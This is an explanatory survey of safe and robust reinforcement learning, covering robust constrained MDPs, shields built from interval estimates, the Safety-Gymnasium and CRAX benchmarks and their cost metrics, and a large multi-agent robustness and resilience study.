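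The two worst cases can also pull the policy in opposite directions. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) give an example with two actions and two possible dynamics, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. Their starting policy always takes the second action. Shifting it towards the first action improves the objective and worsens the constraint by the same amount, so the gradients cancel and learning stops, even though always taking the first action scores better on the whole penalised objective. They prove that such traps can exist even when λ has its ideal value, so tuning the multiplier better would not remove them.

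Their alternative, the epigraph form, avoids adding the two gradients. In terms of return, it works as follows:

1. Fix a target return y.
2. Measure how far the worst-case return falls short of y and how far the worst-case cost exceeds d.
3. Update the policy to reduce whichever of these is larger, and repeat.
4. If both can be brought down to zero, raise y. If not, lower it. Each round halves the range of possible targets.

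On small, randomly generated problems with five constraints, this method quickly found policies that met the constraints and had a good objective value. The Lagrangian methods failed to find an acceptable policy in some of the same settings.

The paper also contained a proof that the method always finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum has withdrawn it. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions, two possible dynamics and no constraint. In this example, gradient descent that starts at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stays close to that policy, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1.

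Finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is provably NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. Both problems remain NP-hard under "rectangular" uncertainty, where the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action, although this assumption makes robust problems without constraints tractable.

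Gradient descent works under some conditions, for example when every policy has only one worst-case dynamics. The delivery robot can violate this condition, because the sticky floor and the slippery floor are both worst cases when its shortfall in return equals its excess cost. The epigraph method is therefore a heuristic that did well on small problems.

The Lagrangian method has a further difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect optimiser. In ordinary constrained problems, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the original, a property called strong duality. The usual proof assumes a single set of dynamics, so it does not apply when the dynamics can change. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) restores the property by letting the agent draw one of several policies at random at the start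 of each episode, as in the coin-tossing argument for tempting policies. The result requires at least one policy that meets the constraints with some margin.

Zhang and colleagues define the worst case of a random mixture of policies as the average of the policies' individual worst cases, as if the dynamics could change depending on which policy was drawn. This is conservative, because the real dynamics are the same for every draw and cannot be the worst for each policy unless the policies' worst cases coincide. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) treats the randomisation as a change to the problem, and argues that strong duality may fail without randomisation.

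Even with mixtures, an algorithm has to find the best policy for a given λ. Standard methods do this by repeatedly choosing the action that looks best in each state. Zhang and colleagues show that this approach works for robust problems and for constrained problems separately, but fails in general for problems that are both. They give an efficient solution for one kind of uncertainty, R-contamination, in which the simulator is correct except that, with a fixed probability, the next state could be anything. Changed friction is a different kind of error because it slightly alters nearly every movement.

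Domain randomisation, a more practical approach, trains a policy on many randomly drawn versions of the simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as prone to unsafe behaviour, and robust safe methods as provably safe but hard to scale. *SPiDR* combines the two by adding uncertainty about the simulator to the safety constraint.

### Shields for uncertain models

Shielding enforces safety separately from the learning algorithm. A shield uses a model of the environment to calculate how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state, and blocks the actions that are too risky. The agent learns with the remaining actions, so the protection applies from the first training step. But the calculation is only as accurate as the model, and most earlier shields assumed that the transition probabilities were known exactly.

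In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities from samples and put an interval around each one. With 95 per cent confidence, all the intervals contain the true values. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. It starts each episode with a risk budget, the highest acceptable probability of breaking a safety rule, and allows an action only if the worst-case expected risk afterwards is within the remaining budget.

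For example, suppose the risk budget is 0.05, and an action might lead to a state from which the lowest achievable risk is 0.3. If the estimated probability of reaching that state is 0.1, the risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the action is within budget. But if the interval around that estimate extends to 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.06 and the robust shield blocks the action.

The guarantee covers the probability of breaking a rule in an episode, not the average cost. With 95 per cent confidence, every policy the shield allows keeps that probability within the required limit in the true environment, during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, given the intervals, the shield blocks nothing unnecessarily, apart from a small numerical error, if the way the model simplifies the states meets a technical condition.

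The experiments covered six small tasks, including a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, with three seeds each and between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. The robust shields met the required probability throughout. Shields built from the estimated probabilities alone often failed to meet it with small and moderate samples, although they often earned high reward. In four of the six tasks, however, the rule only had to hold in half of the episodes. Another task required 99 per cent, which is hard to check with evaluations of 15 episodes. A policy that keeps the rule only 95 per cent of the time would pass 15 in a row with probability 0.46, so the proof is better evidence than the measurement in that task.

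Shields built from interval estimates give lower return when data are scarce, because wide intervals make many harmless actions look dangerous. With the smallest samples in slippery Pac-Man, no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, reward approached that of a shield with the exact probabilities. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 safety-relevant states, so even 1,000 samples per state and action means 4.6 million samples for each available action.

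Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed dataset for agents that cannot explore before deployment. They assume the engineer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. They estimate each transition probability with an interval of half-width √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N)), where N is the number of times the state and action appear in the dataset and δ_T is the allowed chance of error for that transition. Their Frozen Lake task has 64 states, four actions and about three outcomes per action. If a total error chance of 0.1 is split evenly across these transitions, 100 visits to a state and action give a half-width of about 0.22, and 10,000 visits give about 0.02.

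Their shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent could still reach its target safely with a high enough probability by acting as safely as possible from then on. With 90 per cent confidence, this is also true in the real environment. But the shield does not count risks the agent has already taken. If the threshold allows a 20 per cent risk, the shield could allow ten actions in a row that each carry a 10 per cent risk, and the agent would fail with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The guarantee therefore covers each choice separately and does not limit the risk of a whole episode. The budget used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does limit that risk.

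Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones with small datasets and about as well with large ones. In their Pac-Man task, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

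All four benchmarks give negative reward for unsafe states, so a safer policy usually earns a higher return. They are therefore a mild test of how much a shield reduces return. The reduction could be much larger in the speed-limited walker's task, where the unsafe behaviour is also the most rewarding.

Both shields also depend on data from the environment where the policy will act. If the samples come from a simulator with too much friction, collecting more of them only narrows the intervals around the wrong probabilities. An engineer could widen the intervals to cover the expected range of friction, but the shield would then block more actions. Both methods also need a finite model of the states that matter for safety. The models had at most about 5,000 states in the tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, and the larger Pac-Man task of Galesloot and colleagues had 118,000. Zubia and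 colleagues' robot has continuous positions and speeds, so an engineer would first have to divide these into a finite number of cells, and the intervals would have to cover the resulting error.

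## How safe reinforcement learning suites are organised: Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX

The speed-limited walker and the robot that Zubia and colleagues tested under changed mass and friction both come from Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used suite for safe robot control. A suite's designers decide what counts as a cost, how costs add up over an episode and how often current algorithms can solve a task. These choices largely determine what researchers mean when they call a policy safe.

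### From Safety Gym to CRAX

This line of suites starts with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complain that earlier papers each used their own tasks and scoring, which made methods hard to compare. Safety Gym has 18 tasks with constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three goals and two difficulty levels. Another nine tasks have no constraints, so researchers can first check whether a robot learns the task at all.

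Safety Gym connected to the physics simulator MuJoCo through a package that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly. It kept the three robots, added a racing car and a four-legged ant, and introduced speed limits like the walker's. It also added camera images, a pair of robotic hands, and versions in which several agents each control some of a robot's joints.

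CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues introduced in 2026, runs its simulations on a graphics processor, which can handle thousands of copies of a task at once. Its navigation and speed-limit tasks are based on those in Safety-Gymnasium, and four other tasks are new. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the navigation tasks harder, so scores on them can't be compared between the two suites.

The two suites are closer on the speed-limit tasks. The ant trained with PPO-Lagrangian reached a return near 3,000 in both, with a cost that oscillated around 25. This took about 1 million training steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Possible causes of the gap include differences in how the simulators handle contact with the ground and differences between the two PPO implementations.

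Other benchmarks use the same combination of reward and cost outside robotics. *HASARD* (2025) puts the agent in a first-person shooter game, where it sees only the screen, and *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) covers planning problems from operations research, such as scheduling.

### Robot, goal, hazards and level

Safety-Gymnasium names each task after its parts, so SafetyPointGoal1-v0 combines the robot Point with the task Goal at level 1. Point moves on a flat floor and has one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. In Goal, it earns reward for getting closer to a marked circle and a bonus for reaching it. The circle then moves somewhere else.

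Hazards are other circles on the floor. Driving through one has no physical effect, but it adds to the cost. The robot locates the goal and the hazards with a simulated lidar, a range sensor that gives separate readings for each kind of object. Other tasks have vases that the robot must not touch or move, fixed pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. In Safety Gym, level 1 of the Goal task has hazards and one vase, which the robot can hit without adding to the cost. Level 2 has more hazards, and hitting a vase adds to the cost.

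A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each hazard. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell beforehand how large the penalty should be. The robot learns to drive through hazards if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. A separate cost lets the designer set a limit on unsafe behaviour directly.

The separation shows in the programming interface. At each time step, the training program passes an action to a function called step. In the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide to Gymnasium, the standard interface, this function returns the new observation, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a collection of extra information. Safety Gym put the cost in the extra information. Safety-Gymnasium returns it as a value of its own, next to the reward:

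```
observation, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

A program can then add up the two signals separately over an episode. A robustness test also fits naturally at this line, since a tester can change the action just before the call or the observation just after it. Changing the robot's mass or the floor's friction takes more work because the tester has to edit the physical model.

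### Five kinds of constraint

CRAX has eight tasks and five kinds of constraint. The table gives one example of each.

| Constraint | Example task | When the cost arises | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Point Goal: reach a series of goals | Robot hits an obstacle or enters a hazard zone | 12 hazards | 20 hazards |
| Velocity | Humanoid Velocity: run forwards | Speed is above the limit | 1.41 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
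| Height | Humanoid Height: move forwards under a low ceiling | Body is above the maximum height | 1.30 m | 1.00 m |
| Contact | Spider Lift: walk on some of six legs | A restricted foot touches the floor | 2 restricted feet | 4 restricted feet |
| Boundary | Point Circle: circle a fixed point | Robot leaves the permitted area | ±1.125, no hazards | ±0.975, 2 hazards |

The other three tasks also use hazards. In Point Push, the robot pushes a block to a goal, in Walker Pathway the two-legged walker must place its feet between hazard zones, and in Reacher Reach a two-part arm must reach a target without passing over hazards.

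The size of the cost depends on the task. In Safety Gym's benchmark experiments, a step costs 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so hitting two obstacles at once costs the same as hitting one. Under CRAX's speed limit, a humanoid running at 1.42 metres per second likewise incurs the same cost as one running at 5. Height costs, however, grow with the distance above the limit, and the cost of a round hazard zone rises from zero at its edge to a maximum at its centre. A total cost of 20 can therefore mean 20 unsafe steps in one task and many slight violations in another.

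### The limit of 25

The usual limit of 25 on the average episode cost comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments. They wrote that the limit is up to the system's designer, but they used 25 for every task, and the later suites adopted that value.

In a 1,000-step episode where each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time. The limit of 5 that Liu and colleagues used for the car allows the same share, because the car's episodes lasted 200 steps. CRAX uses a limit of 25 for every task, although its episodes range from 200 steps in Reacher Reach to 2,000 in Humanoid Velocity. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the arm may be unsafe for 12.5 per cent of an episode and the humanoid for only 1.25 per cent.

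Ray and colleagues ranked every policy that breaks the cost limit below every policy that keeps it. By this rule, PPO-Lagrangian did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that works the constraint into each policy update. Over the 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 3 per cent of plain PPO's excess cost and 24 per cent of its return, while CPO had 59 per cent of the excess cost and 78 per cent of the return. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost close to the limit but earned almost no reward.

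### What the average hides

The walker that sped for 240 steps in one episode out of ten had an average cost of 24 and passed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that averaging cost in this way treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones and can lead to riskier behaviour. They propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which measures how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

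A different remedy is to average only the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth, a measure known as conditional value at risk. The two measures pick up different problems, as three imaginary walkers show:

| Unsafe steps | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | Average longest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate steps in every episode | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 24 steps in a row in every episode | 24 | 24 | 24 |
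| 240 separate steps in one episode out of ten | 24 | 240 | 0.1 |

All three walkers pass. The longest run shows the problem with the second walker, which stays above the speed limit for 24 steps at a time, but it makes the third look safest. The worst tenth shows the problem with the third walker but not the second. Neither measure shows how far above the speed limit the robot was, because the cost is 1 for any speed above it.

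Cost at the end of training also leaves out costs incurred earlier, which matter if the robot learns on real hardware. Ray and colleagues therefore report the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues report the cumulative violation, which counts only cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, and a policy's episode cost alternates between 0 and 50 during training. Its cost rate is 0.025 per step, the same as for a policy with a constant episode cost of 25. Its cumulative violation is 0.5, because its excess cost averages half the limit over training, while the constant policy's is 0.

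Some algorithms look different by this measure. P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the policy breaks the limit, finished Humanoid Velocity with an average cost of 19.3, well within the limit, but during training it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average.

### Eight algorithms on eight tasks

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms and plain PPO on all 24 combinations of eight tasks and three levels, each for 500 million steps with ten seeds. In the table, a win means the highest return among the algorithms with an average cost below 25.

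| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty weight during training | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Same, with a damped weight | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost allowance to the observation | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the policy breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
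| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update and bounds its expected cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but rarely had the best return. At level 2 of Point Goal, its return was 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. PPO-Lagrangian left most of its cost allowance unused.

The percentages make P3O look less safe than it was, because a pass rate counts narrow and wide failures equally. All seven of P3O's failures had an average cost between 25.2 and 29.0, while PPOSauté often failed by a wide margin, with a cost of 244 at level 1 of Point Push. With a limit of 28 on the same results, P3O would pass 22 of the 24 combinations, FOCOPS 23, and PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID all of them. The cut-off can also decide which algorithm wins. At level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return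 of all eight algorithms, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

An algorithm can also meet the cost limit, or even win, without achieving much. At level 3 of Spider Lift, where the robot may use only two of its six feet, five of the seven safe algorithms earned a return of 0.1 or less, and P3O won with 0.1. The other two, PPOCost and PPOSauté, earned about 17 but had costs above 100. PPO, which ignored the restriction, earned 15.6. In three of the 24 combinations, the limit was so loose that even PPO's cost stayed below 25, and PPO had the best return in two of them.

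Some of the ranking also reflects the settings used rather than the methods themselves. Tomilin and colleagues took settings from a library tuned for tasks without constraints, including PPO's clipping, which they set at 30 per cent instead of the more common 20. When they reduced it to 10 per cent in shorter runs of Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25 to 81 and its cost stayed at about 25. FOCOPS, which does not use clipping, had a return of 50 in the same test.

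Ji and colleagues had found PPO-Lagrangian less reliable. In Safety-Gymnasium, its average cost was within the limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks and five of six speed-limited tasks, or 73 per cent overall. Differences in tasks, programs and training could all contribute to the gap. Ji and colleagues also state that every safe algorithm met the limit on the speed-limited tasks, but in their results a humanoid robot trained with another Lagrangian method had a cost 2.4 times the limit.

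The wins have a further drawback as a measure of robustness. CRAX ranks safe policies by return, and the highest return often goes to a policy whose cost is just below the limit of 25, which leaves little margin for a sensor error or a slippery floor. At level 2 of Point Goal, CRAX would rank PPO-Lagrangian's cautious policy far below the FOCOPS policy, although the cautious policy's cost could triple without exceeding the limit.

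### Learning from images

The results above come from agents that observe positions, speeds and lidar distances. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO and three safe algorithms on 64-by-64-pixel images, taken from the robot's viewpoint or from an external camera. On five of the eight tasks, none of the algorithms learned anything useful from images, not even PPO, which had no safety constraint.

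On the three remaining tasks, every algorithm earned less reward using the robot's own camera than using the numerical readings, and even less using the outside camera. Costs were also harder to keep within the limit with camera input. In Point Push, no algorithm learned to push the block using the outside camera. Since this includes plain PPO, which has no cost constraint, much of the difficulty must come from learning from images rather than from the constraint.

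### How many seeds a comparison needs

CRAX was built mainly for speed. On the three tasks that Tomilin and colleagues timed, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulation steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 on Humanoid Velocity and around a million on the other two, which is 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium is faster when only a few copies are running. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

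They used this speed to find out how many training runs a fair comparison needs. They trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the final scores. The interval's half-width averaged about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and shrank slowly after that. With three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used in their Safety Gym comparison, a mean return of 100 would have an interval from about 60 to 140, so even a sizeable difference between two algorithms could be due to chance.

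The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was around 5 per cent for Point Goal and Point Circle and around 30 per cent for Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. P3O's lead over PPOSauté on level 1 of Walker Pathway (a return of 9,137 against 9,095) is far too small to be meaningful given that uncertainty. A small sample can also make results look more certain than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

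Costs have the same problem. If five seeds give a mean cost of 22 with a half-width of 22 per cent, the interval runs from about 17 to 27, and the algorithm may or may not be safe. Even a precise mean describes the algorithm rather than the single policy an engineer deploys. If nine seeds produce policies with a cost of 15 and the tenth produces one with a cost of 100, the algorithm passes with a mean of 23.5.

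### Perturbations that users add themselves

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX offer a lot of variety, but their designers do not list noisy sensors, altered actions or changed physics among the features. The closest feature is Safety Gym's random layout, which places the goal and the obstacles at random at the start of every episode so that a robot cannot succeed by memorising one route. The standard tasks draw test layouts from the same distribution as training layouts, though Ray and colleagues point out that users could set aside some kinds of layout for testing.

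Difficulty levels are a poor substitute for robustness tests. A tester could train a policy at level 1 and test it at level 3, but in the velocity tasks this changes only the speed limit, which the robot's sensor readings do not include. The walker's limit falls from 2.34 to 1.17 metres per second, and a policy that keeps running at 2.3 has no information about the change, so its failure would not show whether it is robust.

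*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) builds perturbations into a safe reinforcement learning suite. Users can disturb the action (control inputs), the observation (state measurements) and the dynamics (inertial properties such as the robot's mass). The disturbances are repeatable, so users can test two algorithms under the same ones. Robust-Gymnasium later combined perturbations with its own safe tasks, called Safety MuJoCo.

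Researchers who work with Safety-Gymnasium have to write their own perturbations. Zubia and colleagues varied mass and friction. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action, in both training and testing. Without the noise, the same actions led to the same outcome, and a method for avoiding rare bad events has little effect when nothing unexpected happens.

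The method limits the conditional value at risk of the robot's speed or, in the navigation tasks, of its violations. This limit applies to the worst individual time steps rather than the worst episodes. On four level 1 tasks with the robot Point, the method had zero cost, while plain PPO had costs between 38 and 207. The return fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in Button and from 21.9 to 13.6 in Goal, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in Push.

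Each of these figures is a mean over the last ten episodes. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about rare events, since a policy that fails in a quarter of its episodes would still pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues also say that only their method had strictly zero violations, compared with the PPO-based algorithms in Ji and colleagues' published results. Ji and colleagues' results come from the suite's standard tasks, without the added noise.

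Because the noise was present in both training and testing, the experiment does not measure how much it reduced performance. That would require testing the same policy with and without noise. Results would also be easier to compare if other researchers used the same noise, but the standard deviation of 0.05 was one group's choice, and Safety-Gymnasium gives other groups no reason to choose the same value.

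## Perturbing one agent or the whole team: a study of 82,620 experiments

When several agents share a task, anyone who adds noise must also choose its scope, meaning which agents receive it. In an October 2025 study, Li and colleagues trained teams without perturbation, then perturbed either one agent or all of them and measured how much performance each team kept and how well it recovered. They conclude that robustness does not generalise from one kind of perturbation to others, or between one agent and the whole team. Their measurements support the weaker claim that a team's score under one perturbation predicts its score under another less well when the two are of different kinds.

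### What the number counts

The 82,620 experiments are tests of 3,060 trained teams. Li and colleagues trained one team for each combination of 5 seeds, 18 tasks and 34 versions of the training settings (5 × 18 × 34 = 3,060). They tested each team in 27 evaluation settings, with one test without a perturbation, 13 during a perturbation and 13 of recovery afterwards.

The 34 versions differ in their hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or network size. Li and colleagues started from one default version and changed one setting at a time.

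The figure of 34 is hard to reproduce. The study covers three algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose agents differ from one another), but the multiplication has no factor for them. The published options give 22 to 24 versions of each algorithm and 69 in total, and neither matches 34. The study is very large by any count, taking about 230,000 hours on high-end graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card.

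### Four simulated domains

| Domain | What the agents control | Tasks | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Two hands that push, stack, turn, throw and catch objects | 6 | about 80 |
| Quadrotors | Small drones that hold formations, swap places and avoid obstacles | 6 | about 1,600 |
| Traffic | Signals at 25 crossings, or the speeds of cars driving in a line | 3 | about 1,000 |
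| Power-grid voltage | 6, 22 or 38 inverters attached to solar panels | 3 | about 200 |

The hands and quadrotors need precise control, because a small error in one movement can cause a dropped object or a collision. In the two network domains, each agent depends on what the others do. For example, an inverter sees only its own zone of the grid, but the voltage there depends on the power every other zone produces and uses.

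Li and colleagues call these real-world environments, though all the tests ran in simulation. The hand and quadrotor simulators copy existing robots, and the voltage tasks use public grid data. The traffic tasks are further from reality, since their crossings form an artificial five-by-five grid. The simulator also includes a network of 28 crossings in Monaco, but Li and colleagues left it out because its agents do not all have the same observations and actions.

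### Thirteen perturbations

Of the 13 perturbations, six change observations, six change actions, and one changes the environment for the whole team. Each group of six covers random, greedy and learned disturbances, applied to either one agent or all of them.

The greedy attack on observations is the maximum action difference attack that Liu and colleagues used on safe policies. In the learned attack, a trained adversary first picks a target action for an agent, and a gradient search then finds a false observation that leads the agent to take it. The greedy attack on actions picks the action with the lowest estimated value. If the algorithm has no such estimate, it picks the action that is least likely under the agent's policy.

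The whole-team test replaces each agent's action with probability 0.1, and the single-agent test replaces one agent's action with probability 0.2, so how comparable they are depends on team size. These budgets are equivalent for a team of two hands, since both tests replace 0.2 actions per step on average. With 38 inverters, the whole-team test replaces an average of 3.8 actions per step, 19 times as many as the single-agent test.

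The learned attack on a single agent's actions is an exception. According to the study's appendix, it replaces every action of that agent, so it is more like a hostile teammate than a faulty motor. A difference between the results for one agent and for all agents may therefore come from the strength of the disturbance rather than the number of agents disturbed.

The environment test also varies both the physical situation and the scoring. The physical changes include the size of the obstacles, the output of the solar panels and the top speed of the cars. The scoring changes include the reward for turning an object and the reward attached to a collision between quadrotors, which varies from −0.3 to 0.3, so the same flight can get different scores. Li and colleagues report the worst of 50 random draws, which may sometimes be the one with the harshest scoring.

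### Robustness and resilience

The study defines the two quantities separately. Let u be a perturbation from the set U, s₀ an ordinary starting state, t_u the time at which the perturbation ends and s_u the state in which it leaves the system:

J_robust(π) = E over u in U of E[ Σ from t = 0 of γᵗ rₜ ], starting from s₀ with u active throughout

J_resilience(π) = E over u in U of E[ Σ from t = t_u of γᵗ rₜ ], starting from s_u with no perturbation

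Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. On a normal day, a robust grid keeps running steadily despite noisy sensors, small voltage fluctuations and local changes in demand. If an earthquake or a major short circuit causes a large blackout, robustness is how much of the service survives, and resilience is how well the grid stabilises and resumes normal operation.

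Two experiments with pairs of quadrotors show that a team can have one property without the other. In the first, the greedy attack distorted what both drones observed. They flew to roughly the right places but kept drifting away from their goals. When the attack stopped, they reached their goals from the disturbed positions without trouble, so the team was resilient but not robust. In the second, the simulator had more and larger obstacles. The drones still reached their shared goal with minor collisions, but they did badly in the recovery test. One of them accelerated too hard, overshot the goal and had to turn back, and neither managed to hover there steadily. This team was robust but not resilient. (The appendix has the headings of the two cases the wrong way round.)

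The second case also shows a weakness in the recovery test. Each team starts the test from the state it reached under the perturbation, so a robust team usually gets an easier start than a fragile one. The drones had coped well with the extra obstacles, so they started close to their goal, in an unfamiliar position but with no damage to recover from. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would better separate robustness from the ability to recover.

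The resilience formula also measures return in absolute terms. Suppose one team earns 100 before a disturbance and 60 after it, while another earns 50 both before and after. The first team scores higher, although only the second has fully recovered. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares humans with language models, avoids this by measuring each group against the same scenario without a disruption. A score of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have undisturbed. The overall score is the harmonic mean of several indicators, so one low indicator reduces it sharply. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.43.

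*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) studies agents that share a supply of apples. It tracks how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how unequal the shares are and how long agents go between meals, from the start of a disruption through its worst point to the end of the recovery. These measures can distinguish a deep collapse with a full recovery from a small but lasting loss, while a single total may not.

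### When good teamwork predicts robustness

Li and colleagues call a team's performance without a perturbation "cooperation". For each perturbation, they calculated how strongly cooperation correlates with performance under that perturbation, then compared this correlation with the damage done. The more a perturbation hurt performance, the less well cooperation predicted robustness or resilience. The trend was roughly linear, with r = 0.85 for robustness and r = 0.76 for resilience. These values measure how closely the loss of predictive value follows the damage, not how well cooperation predicts robustness or resilience.

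Part of the trend is expected. A very mild perturbation almost repeats the unperturbed test, so the two scores have to agree. A severe one can push every team's score close to the bottom, where chance strongly affects which team scores highest. Engineers can still concentrate on ordinary performance if they expect only mild disturbances, but they have to test for severe ones if they expect those.

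The trend was weak for perturbed actions (r = 0.37, p = 0.19 for robustness). It became significant (r = 0.69) when Li and colleagues removed MADDPG, which resists these perturbations unusually well. But the study tested only three algorithms, so the stronger result applies only to the other two, MAPPO and HAPPO.

The algorithms did not differ significantly overall, but MADDPG did better under action noise, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better under observation noise. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage under action noise to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training, while the other two settle on nearly fixed actions as they improve. This is plausible, and the study's data could test it, because they include MADDPG teams trained with exploration noise from 0.001 to 1. However, the published effect of that noise combines all 13 perturbations, so it doesn't show the effect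 under action noise alone.

Li and colleagues' explanation for observation noise is weaker. They credit the centralised critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG has one too.

### Training settings that help or hurt

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter affected the results more than changing the algorithm. The table lists the main effects, averaged over tasks.

| Setting | Effect | Li and colleagues' explanation |
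|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Worse | Agents with different roles cannot specialise, and a shared policy is more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed |
| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which uses the critic's predictions to judge actions | Worse | Sparse, irregular rewards magnify errors in the predictions |
| PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets during training | Worse | Rewards that keep a stable scale do not need it |
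| Higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy | Better | The critic keeps up with a slowly changing policy |
| Leaky ReLU in place of ReLU inside the network | Better | Units that ReLU leaves at zero in training can switch on under unfamiliar inputs |
| More random exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | Better | The team experiences more states during training |

All six effects were significant at p < 0.001, but the tests overstate how certain they are. The tests of parameter sharing, the critic's learning rate and Leaky ReLU each compare 162 pairs of results, which matches 18 tasks times three algorithms times three scores (cooperation, robustness and resilience). The tests of the other three settings, which apply only to MAPPO and HAPPO, each compare 108 pairs. The three scores come from the same teams, so they are not independent evidence. It is also unclear how the parameter sharing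 test has 162 pairs, because HAPPO does not support parameter sharing.

The first three rows contradict common practice, so Li and colleagues checked them with MAPPO on other benchmarks, without perturbations. The table shows some of the returns.

| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, four agents | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
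| Two-legged runner, six agents | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |
| StarCraft, three marines | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| StarCraft, two stalkers and three zealots | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.2 |

GAE and PopArt help a lot on the simulated robots but make almost no difference in StarCraft. Parameter sharing helps in StarCraft and hurts on the robots, whose agents control different joints. Li and colleagues found that sharing also helped in their traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. The settings in the first table are therefore worth trying, but they may not help in every environment.

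Li and colleagues then picked the best combination of settings for each task. On average, cooperation rose by 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent. Each gain is divided by the gap between the default team's score and an untrained team's, so a small gain can produce a large percentage in tasks where the default team barely learned anything. For example, if an untrained team scores 10, the default team 12 and the tuned team 14, the improvement counts as 100 per cent.

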